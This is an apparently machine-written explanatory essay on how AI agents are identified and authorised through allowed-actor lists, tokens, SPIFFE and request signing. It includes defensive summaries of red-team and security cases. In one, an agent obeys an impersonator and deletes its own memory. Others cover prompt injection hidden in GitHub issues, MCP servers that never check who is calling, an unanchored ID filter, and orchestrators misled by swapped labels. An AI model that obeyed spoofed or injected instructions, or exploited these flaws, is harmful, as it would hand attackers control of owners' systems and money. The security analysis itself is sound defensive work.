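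"Speaks for" also covers every subject, so whoever holds the agent's key can make any statement as the agent, on refunds or anything else. Lampson and colleagues mention weaker versions, such as a key that speaks for someone only on requests to read a file. In *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, Howell and Kotz later extended the calculus to cover such restrictions.

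The logic does not represent time, so a resent refund request supports the same five lines again. Abadi and colleagues do not address replays. Lampson and colleagues handle time outside the formal rules by giving each premise a lifetime, and a conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise. A channel that carries commands also has to deliver each one at most once, which a refund tool needs.

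### Where policy engines get the principal

Many companies no longer write the comparison themselves and instead use a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules written in a special language. Two common ones are Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes such engines as deciding, one request at a time, whether principal p may perform action a on resource r. The program that calls the engine must supply the principal. If the shop moves its refund policy into Cedar, it gets a better language for writing rules, but Cedar still evaluates whichever principal the gateway gives it. In the derivation above, the engine takes over lines 4 and 5.

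Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, joins the two stages in one server. Suppose the refund agent's program asks Kubernetes for a stored password and identifies itself with a certificate. The server first checks that the certificate comes from an authority whose own certificate an administrator has added to the server's configuration. It then reads the user name, `refund-agent`, from one field of the agent's certificate and any group names from another. Next, in the role-based access control stage, the server looks for a rule that ties this user or one of its groups to a role with permission to read stored passwords. If no rule allows the request, the server refuses it. This stage uses only the names and doesn't check the certificate again, so the whole check depends on trusting the configured authority, which has the same role as Kca.

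With agents, there is often more than one candidate for p. A person may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool. Tallam argues that existing engines reduce this chain to a single member, typically the most recent caller. This can happen with MCP because, after an agent authenticates to an MCP server, the server makes its own authenticated request to the final service. South reported in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized this second step, which often relied on custom code. The payment service may therefore identify the principal as `mcp-server`. If its list contains that name, every agent that can reach the server's refund tool can issue refunds, unless the server does its own checking. For the message the payment service received, id(r) = src(r) would hold, but the service still couldn't tell from that identity whether Alice's agent was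 behind the request.

Tallam proposes an additional layer and so has a reason to stress what current engines lack. But the complaint is mostly about what callers include in their queries to those engines. A gateway can pass several names to an engine as extra data if it has trustworthy evidence for each.

### What a long list costs

An attacker who wants a refund can use any entry on the list, so every added name gives the attacker another credential to target.

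A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a list has 40 entries, each with its own credential, and each credential has an independent 1% chance of being stolen during a year. The chance that a given credential stays safe is 0.99, and the chance that all 40 do is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. The chance that a thief gets at least one is therefore:

**1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%**

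The 1% figure is illustrative. At that rate, the chance is about 10% for a list of 10 names and 63% for a list of 100. Cutting the list from 40 names to 20 would lower the chance from 33% to 18%, and so would halving the risk for each credential. To keep the total under 5% with all 40 names, the shop would have to reduce the risk for each credential to about 0.13%.

The weakest assumption here is that the thefts are independent. If all 40 credentials sit on the same server, one break-in may expose them together. The chance of at least one theft could then be as low as 1%, but the thief would get all 40 credentials. However the risks are related, the chance of at least one theft is between 1% and 40%, the sum of the individual risks.

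The calculation should also include the trust root. If the CA's signing key carries the same 1% risk, the total for 40 names rises only from 33.1% to 33.8%, but the total for one name roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Shortening a list is worthwhile, but once it's short, much of the remaining risk lies in the identity source. Stealing the CA's key can also do more damage than stealing an agent's key, because it lets the thief act as anyone rather than as one agent.

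None of this applies if the requester can choose id(r). An attacker then needs no credential and has a close to 100% chance of getting in, however long the list is.

### Is identity the wrong thing to check?

All of this assumes that the requester's identity is a sensible basis for the decision. In *Faramesh*, a January paper from the company developing the system of that name, Fatmi (2026) argues that identity isn't enough for AI agents. An agent keeps the same identity all day while its actions vary from minute to minute. A bare list of names provides no way to distinguish a 40-euro refund from a 4,000-euro one. Fatmi adds that older controls were designed for people, who make requests infrequently and deliberately, whereas agents can make them at machine speed.

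Fatmi's alternative is to check each action just before it happens. The system translates the agent's proposal into a standard form with fields for the actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, possible scale of impact and context. Different wordings of the same action should produce the same form. In one example, requests to "deploy" the payments service to "prod" and to "release" it to "production" produce identical forms. The system then evaluates the form against the policy and current conditions, and it permits the action, refuses it or defers it until something changes, such as a human approving it. A tool runs only if it receives a signed decision for that exact action.

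With such a policy, the shop could cap each refund at 100 euros, hold larger ones for a person and stop the agent once it had paid out 1,000 euros in a day. It could also treat the midnight retry of a 10:02 refund as the same action and block the second payment. The daily total matters because actions that are each permitted can together do something nobody would have permitted. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company, where each step might be fine by itself.

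The evidence that this works comes from Fatmi's own tests, which used synthetic requests on a single Apple workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. A million copies of one request, sent by 64 parallel workers, produced no double execution, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. The tests are decent evidence that such a check can be fast, but weaker evidence that nothing bypasses it, because the reported "coverage" is hard to reconcile with the failed direct calls. Fatmi defines coverage by counting executions that lacked a valid decision, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation, which would mean that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. The paper attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests.

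Fatmi also claims that identity-based systems, by construction, can't provide this kind of control. That seems to depend heavily on how Fatmi defines them. Fatmi models them as deciding from a user, a resource and a permission, and says that any extension able to judge particular actions would rebuild the paper's own design "under a different name". But access control has long taken actions into account, as in Lampson's old example of a rule that Jones may pay invoice 432. The guard described by Lampson and colleagues also checks the operation as well as the principal. The objection is right about bare lists of names like the shop's, and it is a good reason to add conditions on the order, the amount and the day's total.

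Those conditions don't settle who has authority. Two proposals might both refund 40 euros on order 1182, one initiated by Alice, who may approve refunds, and the other by Bob, who may not. The operation, resource and amount are the same, so only the actor field can distinguish them. Fatmi defines that field as the identity on whose behalf the action occurs, and leaves it to existing identity systems to supply. If they supply the wrong name, the check will give the same wrong result every time, and the hash will protect the wrong name from alteration. Fatmi says explicitly that the standard form doesn't replace identity controls.

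The shop could write a policy that ignores the actor. It might allow anyone to trigger one refund of up to 50 euros on a returned item, paid only to the card used to buy it, since an impostor would gain little from that. This works when the facts of the action are enough to justify it, but not for an exception to the refund limit or a change to the policy itself, which are justified by a particular person's right to decide.

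Requiring human approval doesn't remove the need to verify who sent a message. When Fatmi's system defers a 400-euro refund, it waits for an approval and then evaluates the refund again with the approval included. If the approval arrives as a line of text reading `approved_by: alice`, the system has to establish that Alice sent it, which requires a channel whose messages can be reliably attributed to her.

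## How lists fail when the actor's name cannot be trusted

Researchers have documented all three kinds of fault in working systems: a wrong list, a wrong name and a wrong comparison. Most cases involve a wrong name.

### A name that the requester can change

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break six AI agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, had access to email and talked to people on Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions.

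In their eighth case study, an outsider repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the outsider to its owner, Chris. The outsider then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was still the outsider's.

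Next, the outsider opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. This time the display name and the tone of the messages convinced Ash, and it began to comply with a request to shut the system down. It also deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of people, and the outsider was able to rename it and reassign administrative access.

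The agent could see a mismatch in the old channel because the history there linked the outsider's ID to the refused requests. In the new channel it apparently had nothing to compare the ID with. Its permanent instructions gave the owner's name but not his ID.

Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest writing the owner's user ID into those instructions. The ID is the same in every channel. Discord assigns it and the account holder can't edit it, so it works much like the sender's number in Lampson's message system. If the shop took refund approvals over Discord, a warehouse worker could change his name to `alice` in a few seconds, but his messages would still arrive with his own ID.

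This repair is only partial, as they acknowledge. It works within Discord, but an agent that also receives email or messages from other agents may have no stable ID to check there. The language model would also still compare the IDs itself, and an attacker could persuade it not to. A few lines of ordinary code could instead compare the ID before the message reached the model, and would do so the same way in every channel. The test agents could also edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, so an attacker who tricked an agent once could get it to replace the owner's ID with the attacker's.

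The case involved one outsider and one agent running on Kimi K2.5. It shows that this can happen with a capable model, but not how often.

### A caller that nobody identifies

Ash at least had a name to consider. Many MCP servers carry out requests without establishing who sent them.

Suppose Alice signs in to the payment service on Monday morning through the shop's MCP server. The server keeps her credential so she doesn't have to sign in again for every refund. At noon, a contractor's script reaches the same server over the network and calls the refund tool. The server uses the stored credential, the payment service receives a valid login, and the refund goes through. The server never checked who was calling, so the contractor didn't have to steal a credential or lie about who he was.

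*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this *caller identity confusion* and traces it to the way requests reach an MCP server. In an ordinary web application, the program the user signs in to keeps track of her identity and sends it with each request. With MCP, requests come through a language model, often run by another company, and the server can't rely on the model to pass on the user's identity. Developers often respond by getting the user's authorization once and storing it. Huang and colleagues blame these implementations rather than the MCP specification, which lets a server reuse an authorization but leaves developers to decide whom it covers.

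To find out how common the problem is, they built a tool called MCPAuthChecker and ran it on 6,137 Python or JavaScript MCP servers from two existing collections. The tool first finds the points in a server's code where an incoming call turns into an action, which takes some work because developers register their tools in many ways. From each point it follows the code to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check that applies to that call. If a check's effect is unclear, the tool starts the server, makes the call and tests whether it succeeds.

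By this measure, 2,846 of the servers (46.4%) were insecure. Adding up the categories in the paper's breakdown gives three groups, which overlap:

- 1,279 servers had tools with no authorization check at all.
- 242 checked once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.
- 1,639 made some checks while running, but these relied on state held in memory or covered calls inconsistently.

The second group most clearly matches Alice's Monday morning, but it is by far the smallest. The second and third groups together include at most 1,881 servers, or about 31% of the sample. That doesn't support the abstract's statement that "most MCP servers" rely on persistent authorization. Missing checks are a large part of the problem and are simpler to explain.

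The headline percentage is also inexact. The breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure and 2,846 as insecure, but leaves the other 737 unclassified. Excluding those would raise the insecure share to 52.7%. The percentage could also be too high, because a secure server can look insecure if the tool misses an authorization check. When Huang and colleagues evaluated the tool on a sample of 100 projects, it missed between 8% and 10% of the authorization it should have detected.

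The danger depends on who can reach the servers. An attacker must be able to send requests to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. A server that lacks a check may do little harm if it runs on Alice's laptop and only her own agent can contact it. Huang and colleagues studied code and ran tests on their own machines, so they didn't measure how many servers are exposed in practice. In a separate look at 87 popular projects, they found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. That is a much lower rate than 46.4%, but these programs are widely used and the consequences are severe. Popularity didn't seem to protect against the broader problem either, since only about 35% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (a rough sign of popularity) counted as secure.

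Their main fix ties each authorization to one caller. When a client connects, the server creates a session that contains the access token, the client's identifier and the connection. It checks every later call against that session, so a second client can't use the first one's authorization.

The idea is sound, but the sample code compares the expected client identifier from a stored file with a name that the connecting client supplies, so a contractor who sends the right name would get a session. The design also relies on the server remembering the client between requests on a connection. The July 2026 version of MCP doesn't allow servers to identify the client this way, so each request would have to include its own evidence, such as a token or a signature.

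Sandboxing the server would limit what a stranger could do with it, but Huang and colleagues note that this doesn't resolve the confusion about callers. An allowed-actor list wouldn't help either until the server had a trustworthy name to look up.

### The right ID, compared wrongly

Checking a permanent ID can also fail, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) found in August 2025. The check was an allowed-actor list like those that guard many AI agents, although no AI agent was involved in this case.

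AWS publishes some of its software on GitHub, a site where people store and collaborate on code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a *pull request*. Some AWS projects used a service called CodeBuild to build and test proposed changes automatically. This is risky because building a program usually means running code from the proposed change, and CodeBuild keeps GitHub credentials in the build machine's memory. The projects therefore had a filter that allowed only approved people, identified by their GitHub user IDs, to trigger a build.

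GitHub's account numbers are good identifiers because each is unique and, unlike a display name, the user can't change it. But the AWS filters treated their lists as *regular expressions*, which are patterns for searching text. A regular expression matches if it occurs anywhere in the text, unless its author marks the start with `^` and the end with `$`, and the AWS filters had neither mark.

Suppose the approved account ID is 12345. The pattern `12345` accepts that account, but it also accepts account 991234567, which contains the same five digits in a row. The pattern `^12345$` accepts only 12345. A list with several entries also needs parentheses, because the vertical bar that means "or" splits the whole pattern in two. `^12345|67890$` accepts any number that starts with 12345 or ends with 67890. The correct form is `^(12345|67890)$`.

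GitHub hands out its numbers in sequence, so long new IDs inevitably contain short old ones. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, the account by the security company that discovered the fault, a new ID containing any given six-digit ID would come up roughly every five days. The approved people at AWS mostly had old accounts, with IDs of six or seven digits. Wiz found the same fault in four repositories:

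- `aws-sdk-js-v3`, the library that JavaScript programs use to work with AWS
- `aws-lc`, a general-purpose cryptography library
- `amazon-corretto-crypto-provider`, another cryptography project
- `open-data-registry`, a catalog of public datasets

Wiz obtained an ID that passed the filter for the JavaScript library and used it to gain full control of the repository. Wiz then stopped and reported the problem. The library is widely used, including in the website where customers manage their AWS accounts, so a malicious change could have spread very far.

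AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), a security bulletin, confirms the fault in all four repositories and describes it as a mistake in the projects' setup, not a flaw in CodeBuild. AWS says that the research introduced no inappropriate code and affected no customers, and that its logs show nobody else used the fault. Wiz sells security products, so it has some reason to stress the harm that was possible, and AWS has some reason to stress that none occurred. The two accounts agree on the facts, but only AWS could examine its logs.

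Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025. Two days later AWS added the missing marks and revoked the credential Wiz had obtained. AWS later strengthened credential protection during builds, and now offers a setting that holds a build until someone approves the pull request in a comment. Both companies published their accounts on 15 January 2026.

The filter received a genuine number, and the approved IDs belonged to the right people. Testing the filter with one longer number would have exposed the fault.

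### What AI coding agents check on GitHub

AI coding agents now work in much the same setting. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer versions of their agents for GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. Someone might start a run by opening an *issue* (a bug report or request) or mentioning the agent in a comment. The agent may then have broad access. Anthropic's documentation for its version, Claude Code Action, asks users to install an app that can read and write the repository's files, issues and pull requests.

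Strangers can open issues on a public repository, so both companies restrict who can start a run. By default, Claude Code Action looks up the account that triggered the run and requires it to have write access to the repository. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting exempts specific users from that requirement, or everyone if it contains an asterisk. The `allowed_bots` setting takes the usernames of permitted bots, or an asterisk to permit all bots.

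OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes the same default for OpenAI's version. The project's introductory page, *codex action*, explains that `allow-users` lists additional GitHub usernames and `allow-bots` lets bots skip the permission check. `allow-bots` is off unless someone turns it on. *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (2026), an independent guide published in May, describes `allow-bots` more narrowly, as covering only GitHub's own built-in bot, and mentions a newer setting, `allow-bot-users`, for naming specific bots. The difference may reflect a change between versions.

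The username lists are less stable than the numeric IDs in the AWS filters because a person can change their GitHub username, and someone else may then be able to register the old one. The permission check avoids this problem because it looks up the account's current rights on GitHub.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that Claude Code Action used to let through any account whose name ended in `[bot]`, whatever its permissions. GitHub adds that ending to the accounts of GitHub Apps, programs that act on the site under their own names. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on a public repository without being installed there. The rule must have seemed reasonable if most apps that contact a repository are ones its administrators have installed, but a genuine `[bot]` ending doesn't show that they installed a particular app.

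Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human, so a stranger's app could use the other mode to start a run and supply the text that the agent read. RyotaK, a security researcher, reported this to Anthropic on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by applying the human check in both modes, which keeps bots out by default.

A more careful list would have prevented this failure, because the identity was correct and the comparison worked as written, but the rule admitted a group that anyone could join. A repository owner who sets `allowed_bots` to an asterisk recreates the vulnerability, since a bot can match without being installed on the repository. Naming two or three trusted bots is much safer.

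### The actor may not be the author

On GitHub, the *actor* is the account whose action started the run. These settings all check the actor, but not who wrote the text the agent then reads.

The person who triggers an agent and the person who wrote the text it reads are often different people. Suppose a stranger reports a bug, and a maintainer of the project replies, "@claude, can you fix this?" The maintainer is the actor and passes the check. The agent then reads the stranger's report, which may contain instructions in an HTML comment that the maintainer can't see on the page. Claude Code Action removes several kinds of hidden text, but new ways of hiding it may get past the filter. A customer's email that reads "refund all my orders" causes the same problem for a shop.

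The text can also change after the check. RyotaK describes how someone with permission to edit issues could alter one after a trusted person had opened it but before the agent fetched it. The issue would still carry the trusted person's name when the action checked it. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. That rule depends on using the correct trigger time. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reported in August that the action could check one person's permission but take the cutoff time from another person's later event. No fix had been confirmed as of 24 August 2026.

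RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example configuration for sorting new issues let anyone start a run, and many projects had copied it. Attackers exploited variants of this mistake, including one in the GitHub setup of Cline, another AI coding tool, on 17 February 2026.

A stricter list of actors doesn't solve the authorship problem. The action could check the author of every issue and comment it reads against a second list, but a public project wants bug reports from strangers, and an agent that ignored them would be of little use for sorting issues. It is probably better to assume that a stranger may have written part of what the agent reads, and to limit what the agent can do. For example, an agent that only suggests labels for new issues doesn't need permission to change the code.

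### When a language model reads the label

Ordinary code made the comparison in all of the GitHub cases. But when one agent hands work to others, a language model may choose among them after reading a short description of each. This choice can work like an authorization decision, even if nobody has written a list.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each task, an orchestrator chooses among four subagents. It can't change files itself, so its choice determines which subagent can. One subagent has a risky goal. It may ignore a danger, follow an attacker's instructions or try to gain authority. The other three try to do what the user wants. Each subagent may have a label giving its model, its tier (a company's strongest model or a cheaper one) or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. Some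 tasks show truthful labels, and others swap them.

The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, with harms such as a cleaning script that deletes too much or a web page with hidden instructions. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems and obtained 27,826 valid runs. The systems combined eight orchestrator models with three *harnesses*, the programs that start the subagents and return their answers. The comparisons of true and swapped labels come from the eight systems that used a harness called OpenCode.

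The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect was smaller at later stages. The share of tasks in which the risky subagent received part of the work rose from 62.3% to 77.7%. The share in which its response determined what was carried out, the measure closest to actual harm, rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

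Other labels also affected whether the orchestrator included the risky subagent in its first call. Reversing the tier labels raised the share of tasks in which it did so from 12.3% to 33.9%. Swapping the model names raised the share from 21.9% to 33.5%.

These figures may overstate the effect of the labels alone. Mao and colleagues say that a task can change a label while keeping the model behind it the same, but in their three worked examples, the subagent models changed too. In the family example, the truthful version used models from several families, while the altered version used four copies of one model, labeled as outsiders. If the overall percentages compare tasks in the same way, some of the difference could come from the models, a problem that changing only the label would avoid.

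The orchestrators also usually continued to trust a risky response when another subagent contradicted it, acting on it in 72.0% of such runs, averaged across the systems. Contradictions were fairly rare, though. When the orchestrator could consult as few subagents as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

Mao and colleagues then tried three repairs, using a single orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, added proof that the labels were genuine, or required a check before any change to the files. Another language model scored the harm at the end of each run, and higher scores are worse:

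| | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels proven genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Harm increased in all three harnesses after the labels were proved genuine, although the change in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues explain that proof leaves the label in place and makes it more credible. A subagent can be the model it claims to be and still have read a poisoned web page.

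They conclude that hiding the labels helped most consistently, and it improved 20 of the 24 results across their eight measures. But it didn't reliably reduce the final harm, which rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Checking first didn't reliably reduce the harm either, and under OpenCode it raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

These results show what can happen when a system gives a verified name to a language model and lets the model decide how much authority the name deserves. They don't show that verified identity is useless. The shop could instead set each helper's permissions in code, so that no label would let the photo helper issue refunds.

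### Which failures a better list would have prevented

In the table, a "better list" is one with different entries, while the identity source, the comparison and the rest of the system stay the same.

| Case | Step that broke | Would a better list alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider takes the owner's Discord display name | Authentication: the agent accepted a name that the sender could edit | No. Chris was the right owner to name. The agent needed to check his user ID in every channel. |
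| MCP server reuses one user's authorization for other callers | Identification: the server never established who was calling | No. The server had no trustworthy name to look up. |
| CodeBreach | Comparison: the pattern accepted longer IDs that contained an approved one | No. The approved IDs were correct, but the pattern needed marks for the start and end. |
| Claude Code Action admits every GitHub App | List: the rule admitted a group that anyone could join | Yes. Naming trusted bots would have kept strangers' apps out. |
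| Trusted actor starts a run that reads a stranger's text | Scope of the check: it covered the person who started the run, not the author | No. The actor was entitled to start the run. |
| Orchestrator relies on swapped subagent labels | Authentication and authorization: a model granted authority on the basis of unverified labels | No. An attacker could copy any label on the list, and a genuine label wouldn't make the advice safe. |

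## Where a trusted identity can come from

Fixing most of those failures requires a more reliable name rather than a better list. Before a gateway can have a reliable name for an agent, someone has to *enroll* the agent, which means recording its name and some way to recognize it later. When the agent makes a request, it presents evidence that it is the enrolled agent, and the gateway relies on someone to vouch for that evidence.

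The simplest method is to put an API key in the agent's settings. The payment service then treats any request with that key as coming from `refund-agent`. But static keys don't prove identity, as NIST pointed out in its August post. More careful methods tie the name to something harder to copy.

### Recognizing a program by where it runs

A program that fetches its credential from a secure store has to prove its identity to the store, which seems to require another credential. Many teams handle this by leaving a password in a file. *Workload attestation* instead identifies the program by what the machine running it can report about it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is the best-known standard for this, and SPIRE is its main implementation.

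The shop could set it up like this:

1. The shop creates a *trust domain*, such as `shop.example`, with its own signing key. Every name in the domain includes it, so the refund agent becomes `shop.example/refund-agent`.
2. An administrator enrolls the agent by writing a rule. The rule might give that name to any process that runs from a particular container image, under a particular service account, on the shop's own machines.
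3. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on. The evidence might be a statement signed by the cloud provider, or a key built into the machine's security chip.
4. The refund agent's process asks the helper for an identity, without sending a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and asks the container software which image and account that process has.
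5. If the evidence fits the rule, the server signs an identity document that ties the name to a public key. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and SPIRE renews them automatically.

The fourth step recovers what Lampson's message system had, since the operating system supplies the facts about the sender.

When the agent connects to the refund gateway, the gateway verifies that the shop's trust domain signed the agent's certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired and that the agent holds the matching private key. It then checks whether `shop.example/refund-agent` is on its list. The contractor who took a copy of the container home can't get this identity, because his laptop can't pass as one of the shop's machines. If the shop starts a second container for the Christmas rush, that container gets its identity without anyone editing the list.

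The rule checks only what its author specifies. If it checks the service account but not the image, a test script that runs under the same account also gets the `refund-agent` identity. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system can probably give the helper false answers. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, this kind of identity authenticates the container but not its content, so the agent keeps its certificate after reading an email that tells it to refund everything. The shop's language model runs outside the container and the agent calls it over the network, so the certificate is no evidence of which model chose the refund.

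Still, this is the part of agent identity that works best today. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and related work as ready for production, a rating they give no other standard they evaluate. They also note that SPIFFE supplies an identity but no permissions. Commercial products have started to support it, including HashiCorp's Vault, software for storing secrets, which added built-in support for SPIFFE identities in version 1.21.

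### Tokens from the company's identity provider

Many companies already have an *identity provider*, a service such as Microsoft Entra ID that employees sign in to before they open their email or the sales system. The same service can enroll programs. An administrator registers the refund agent, the agent proves its identity to the provider with a secret or a certificate, and the provider returns a signed token that the agent attaches to its requests.

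These tokens often use a format called JSON Web Token, which is a set of named fields with a signature. Four of the fields matter most for an allowed-actor list:

| Field | In the shop's token | What the gateway should check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `login.shop.example` | The gateway trusts this provider, and the signature matches the provider's public key. |
| Subject (`sub`) | `refund-agent` | This name is on the list. |
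| Audience (`aud`) | `refund-gateway` | The provider made the token for this gateway and not for another service. |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:30 | The time has not passed. |

The other checks are necessary even when the signature is valid. Suppose the agent also looks up prices on a supplier's server, and sends it a token with the audience `price-list`. If the refund gateway ignores the audience field, the supplier can forward that token to the gateway and issue refunds as `refund-agent`.

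The issuer field is just as important, because a subject has to be unique only within one issuer. Another company's identity provider may have its own `refund-agent`. If the gateway accepts tokens from both providers, the shop's list needs to contain pairs of issuer and subject, such as (`login.shop.example`, `refund-agent`), instead of subjects alone.

The identity provider has the same power here as the certification authority in the "speaks for" logic, because the gateway accepts whatever name the provider puts in the subject field. A valid token also doesn't make up for a weak sign-in. If the agent signs in with a password from a configuration file, a thief who copies the file can keep requesting new tokens, each with a valid signature and a short expiry.

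The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses this approach for its optional authorization over HTTP, which builds on OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a common framework that lets one program call another without handing over a user's password. Since June 2025, MCP's authorization rules have required servers to check that a token was issued for them, and have forbidden them to pass a client's token to another service. A server that follows these rules would refuse the supplier's forwarded token. The rules don't create an identity for the agent, though. Otsuka and colleagues describe identity as outside MCP's scope by design, so the server gets its names from whichever token issuer it trusts.

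### When the provider's own check fails

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft Entra ID (CVE-2025-55241) that would have let him act as an administrator in almost any organization using the service.

Entra keeps each customer organization in a separate directory, called a *tenant*. Microsoft's own services used internal credentials called actor tokens to call one another on behalf of users. In these calls, an unsigned outer layer named the user and contained an actor token, signed by Microsoft, that identified the calling service. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for reading and changing directories, accepted this combination without properly checking that the actor token came from the same tenant as the user.

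Mollema could therefore obtain an actor token in his own test tenant, wrap it in an outer layer that named an administrator in another tenant, and send it to the old interface. He needed only the other tenant's identifier, which is public, and the user's internal number, which an attacker could find or guess. Extra sign-in checks, such as a code on the administrator's phone, didn't prevent this because nobody was signing in. Reading the directory this way also left no trace in the victim's logs.

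This resembles the case in which an agent's signed request includes the words "requested by alice". The interface had good evidence that a service had sent the request, but it treated the service's statement about the user as if it came from the user. A check restricting each service to users in its own tenant would have contained the damage, but that check failed.

Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report, disclosed it in September 2025, and reported no sign that anyone had abused it. Customers could not have prevented the problem by maintaining better lists of administrators, because the lists were correct and the fault was in the old interface, which could derive a false name from a token.

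An organization can't easily avoid this dependence on its provider, but it can limit what someone can do with one false name. The shop could require a person to approve refunds above 100 euros through a channel that doesn't use the same provider. Such approval seems excessive for a kettle refund but more reasonable for a change to the refund policy.

### A token that anyone can use, and one that needs a key

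Most of these tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. If the agent's program writes its token to a debugging log at 10:05, everyone who can read the log can issue refunds until the token expires at 10:30. Short lifetimes reduce the damage, but software can use a stolen token within a second.

*Proof of possession* makes a copied token insufficient. One method is called DPoP, for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, and works as follows:

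1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it shows the identity provider the public key and proves that it has the private one. The provider puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each request, the agent signs a small statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The gateway verifies this signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses statements that are old or that it has already seen.

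Someone who finds the token in the log can't produce the signed statement. Someone who also captures the statement can't use it for a different address, and can't reuse it if the gateway remembers the unique numbers. But the statement doesn't cover the body of the request, so the encrypted connection has to protect the amount of the refund.

SPIFFE certificates provide proof of possession too, because the agent must use its private key when it opens the connection. But SPIFFE can also issue identities as JSON Web Tokens, which are bearer tokens. So a gateway operator who hears that an agent "uses SPIFFE" still needs to ask which form it uses.

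| Evidence that reaches the gateway | What an impostor needs | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | A copy of the key | Until somebody replaces it |
| Bearer token | A copy of the token | Until the token expires |
| Token with DPoP | The token and the agent's private key | Until the token expires, or longer if the impostor can renew it |
| SPIFFE certificate | The private key, or a process that fits the enrollment rule | Until the certificate expires, or for as long as the process keeps fitting the rule |

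The table leaves out an attacker who takes control of the agent without copying anything. This attacker can make the agent sign anything, using its own key on its own machine.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, but has the same reservation about hijacked agents. He also warns against keeping a short-lived access token in the same place as a *refresh token*, which many systems give a program to exchange for new access tokens. A thief who steals both can keep getting new access tokens, so the short lifetime of each one offers little protection.

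Thakker prefers a setup in which the agent never holds the credential and so can't leak it. A proxy (a go-between program) verifies the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for one call and attaches it after the request has left the agent. But a proxy that attaches credentials to any request it receives is a confused deputy, a program that others can trick into misusing its authority. If the proxy uses one shared credential for ten agents, nobody can tell from the logs at the far end which agent made a call. Thakker also notes that moving the secret into a store on the agent's own machine doesn't make it any safer.

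NIST similarly wrote in its August post that organizations can already use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single audience, and that methods such as DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. The post referred readers to a draft on managing tokens, and on 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Since the technology is available, the shop's reasons for staying with an API key are mostly that it is convenient and that some services accept nothing else. For those services, Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep the key out of the agent.

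### Bots that sign their requests to a website

SPIFFE and identity providers both depend on an administrator who enrolls the agent. But a customer may send a shopping agent to the shop's public website that nobody at the shop has heard of. Websites have usually recognized automated visitors by a name in the request, which any program can copy, or by their network address, which can change and which unrelated programs may share.

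*Web Bot Auth* is an effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, to have bots sign their requests. The IETF set up a working group for it in 2025. Under the drafts from that period, an operator enrolls its bot by publishing public keys at a standard location on its own domain. A company that runs shopping agents, for example, might publish its keys on `buyer-bot.example`. Its agent would then sign selected parts of each request and include the signature's creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key and a pointer to the domain.

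The shop's website fetches the published keys, verifies the signature and checks the times. If the checks pass, the request came from someone who can sign with a key that `buyer-bot.example` has published. The link between the key and the name depends on control of the domain, and therefore on the certificate system that browsers use to tell a bank's website from a copy.

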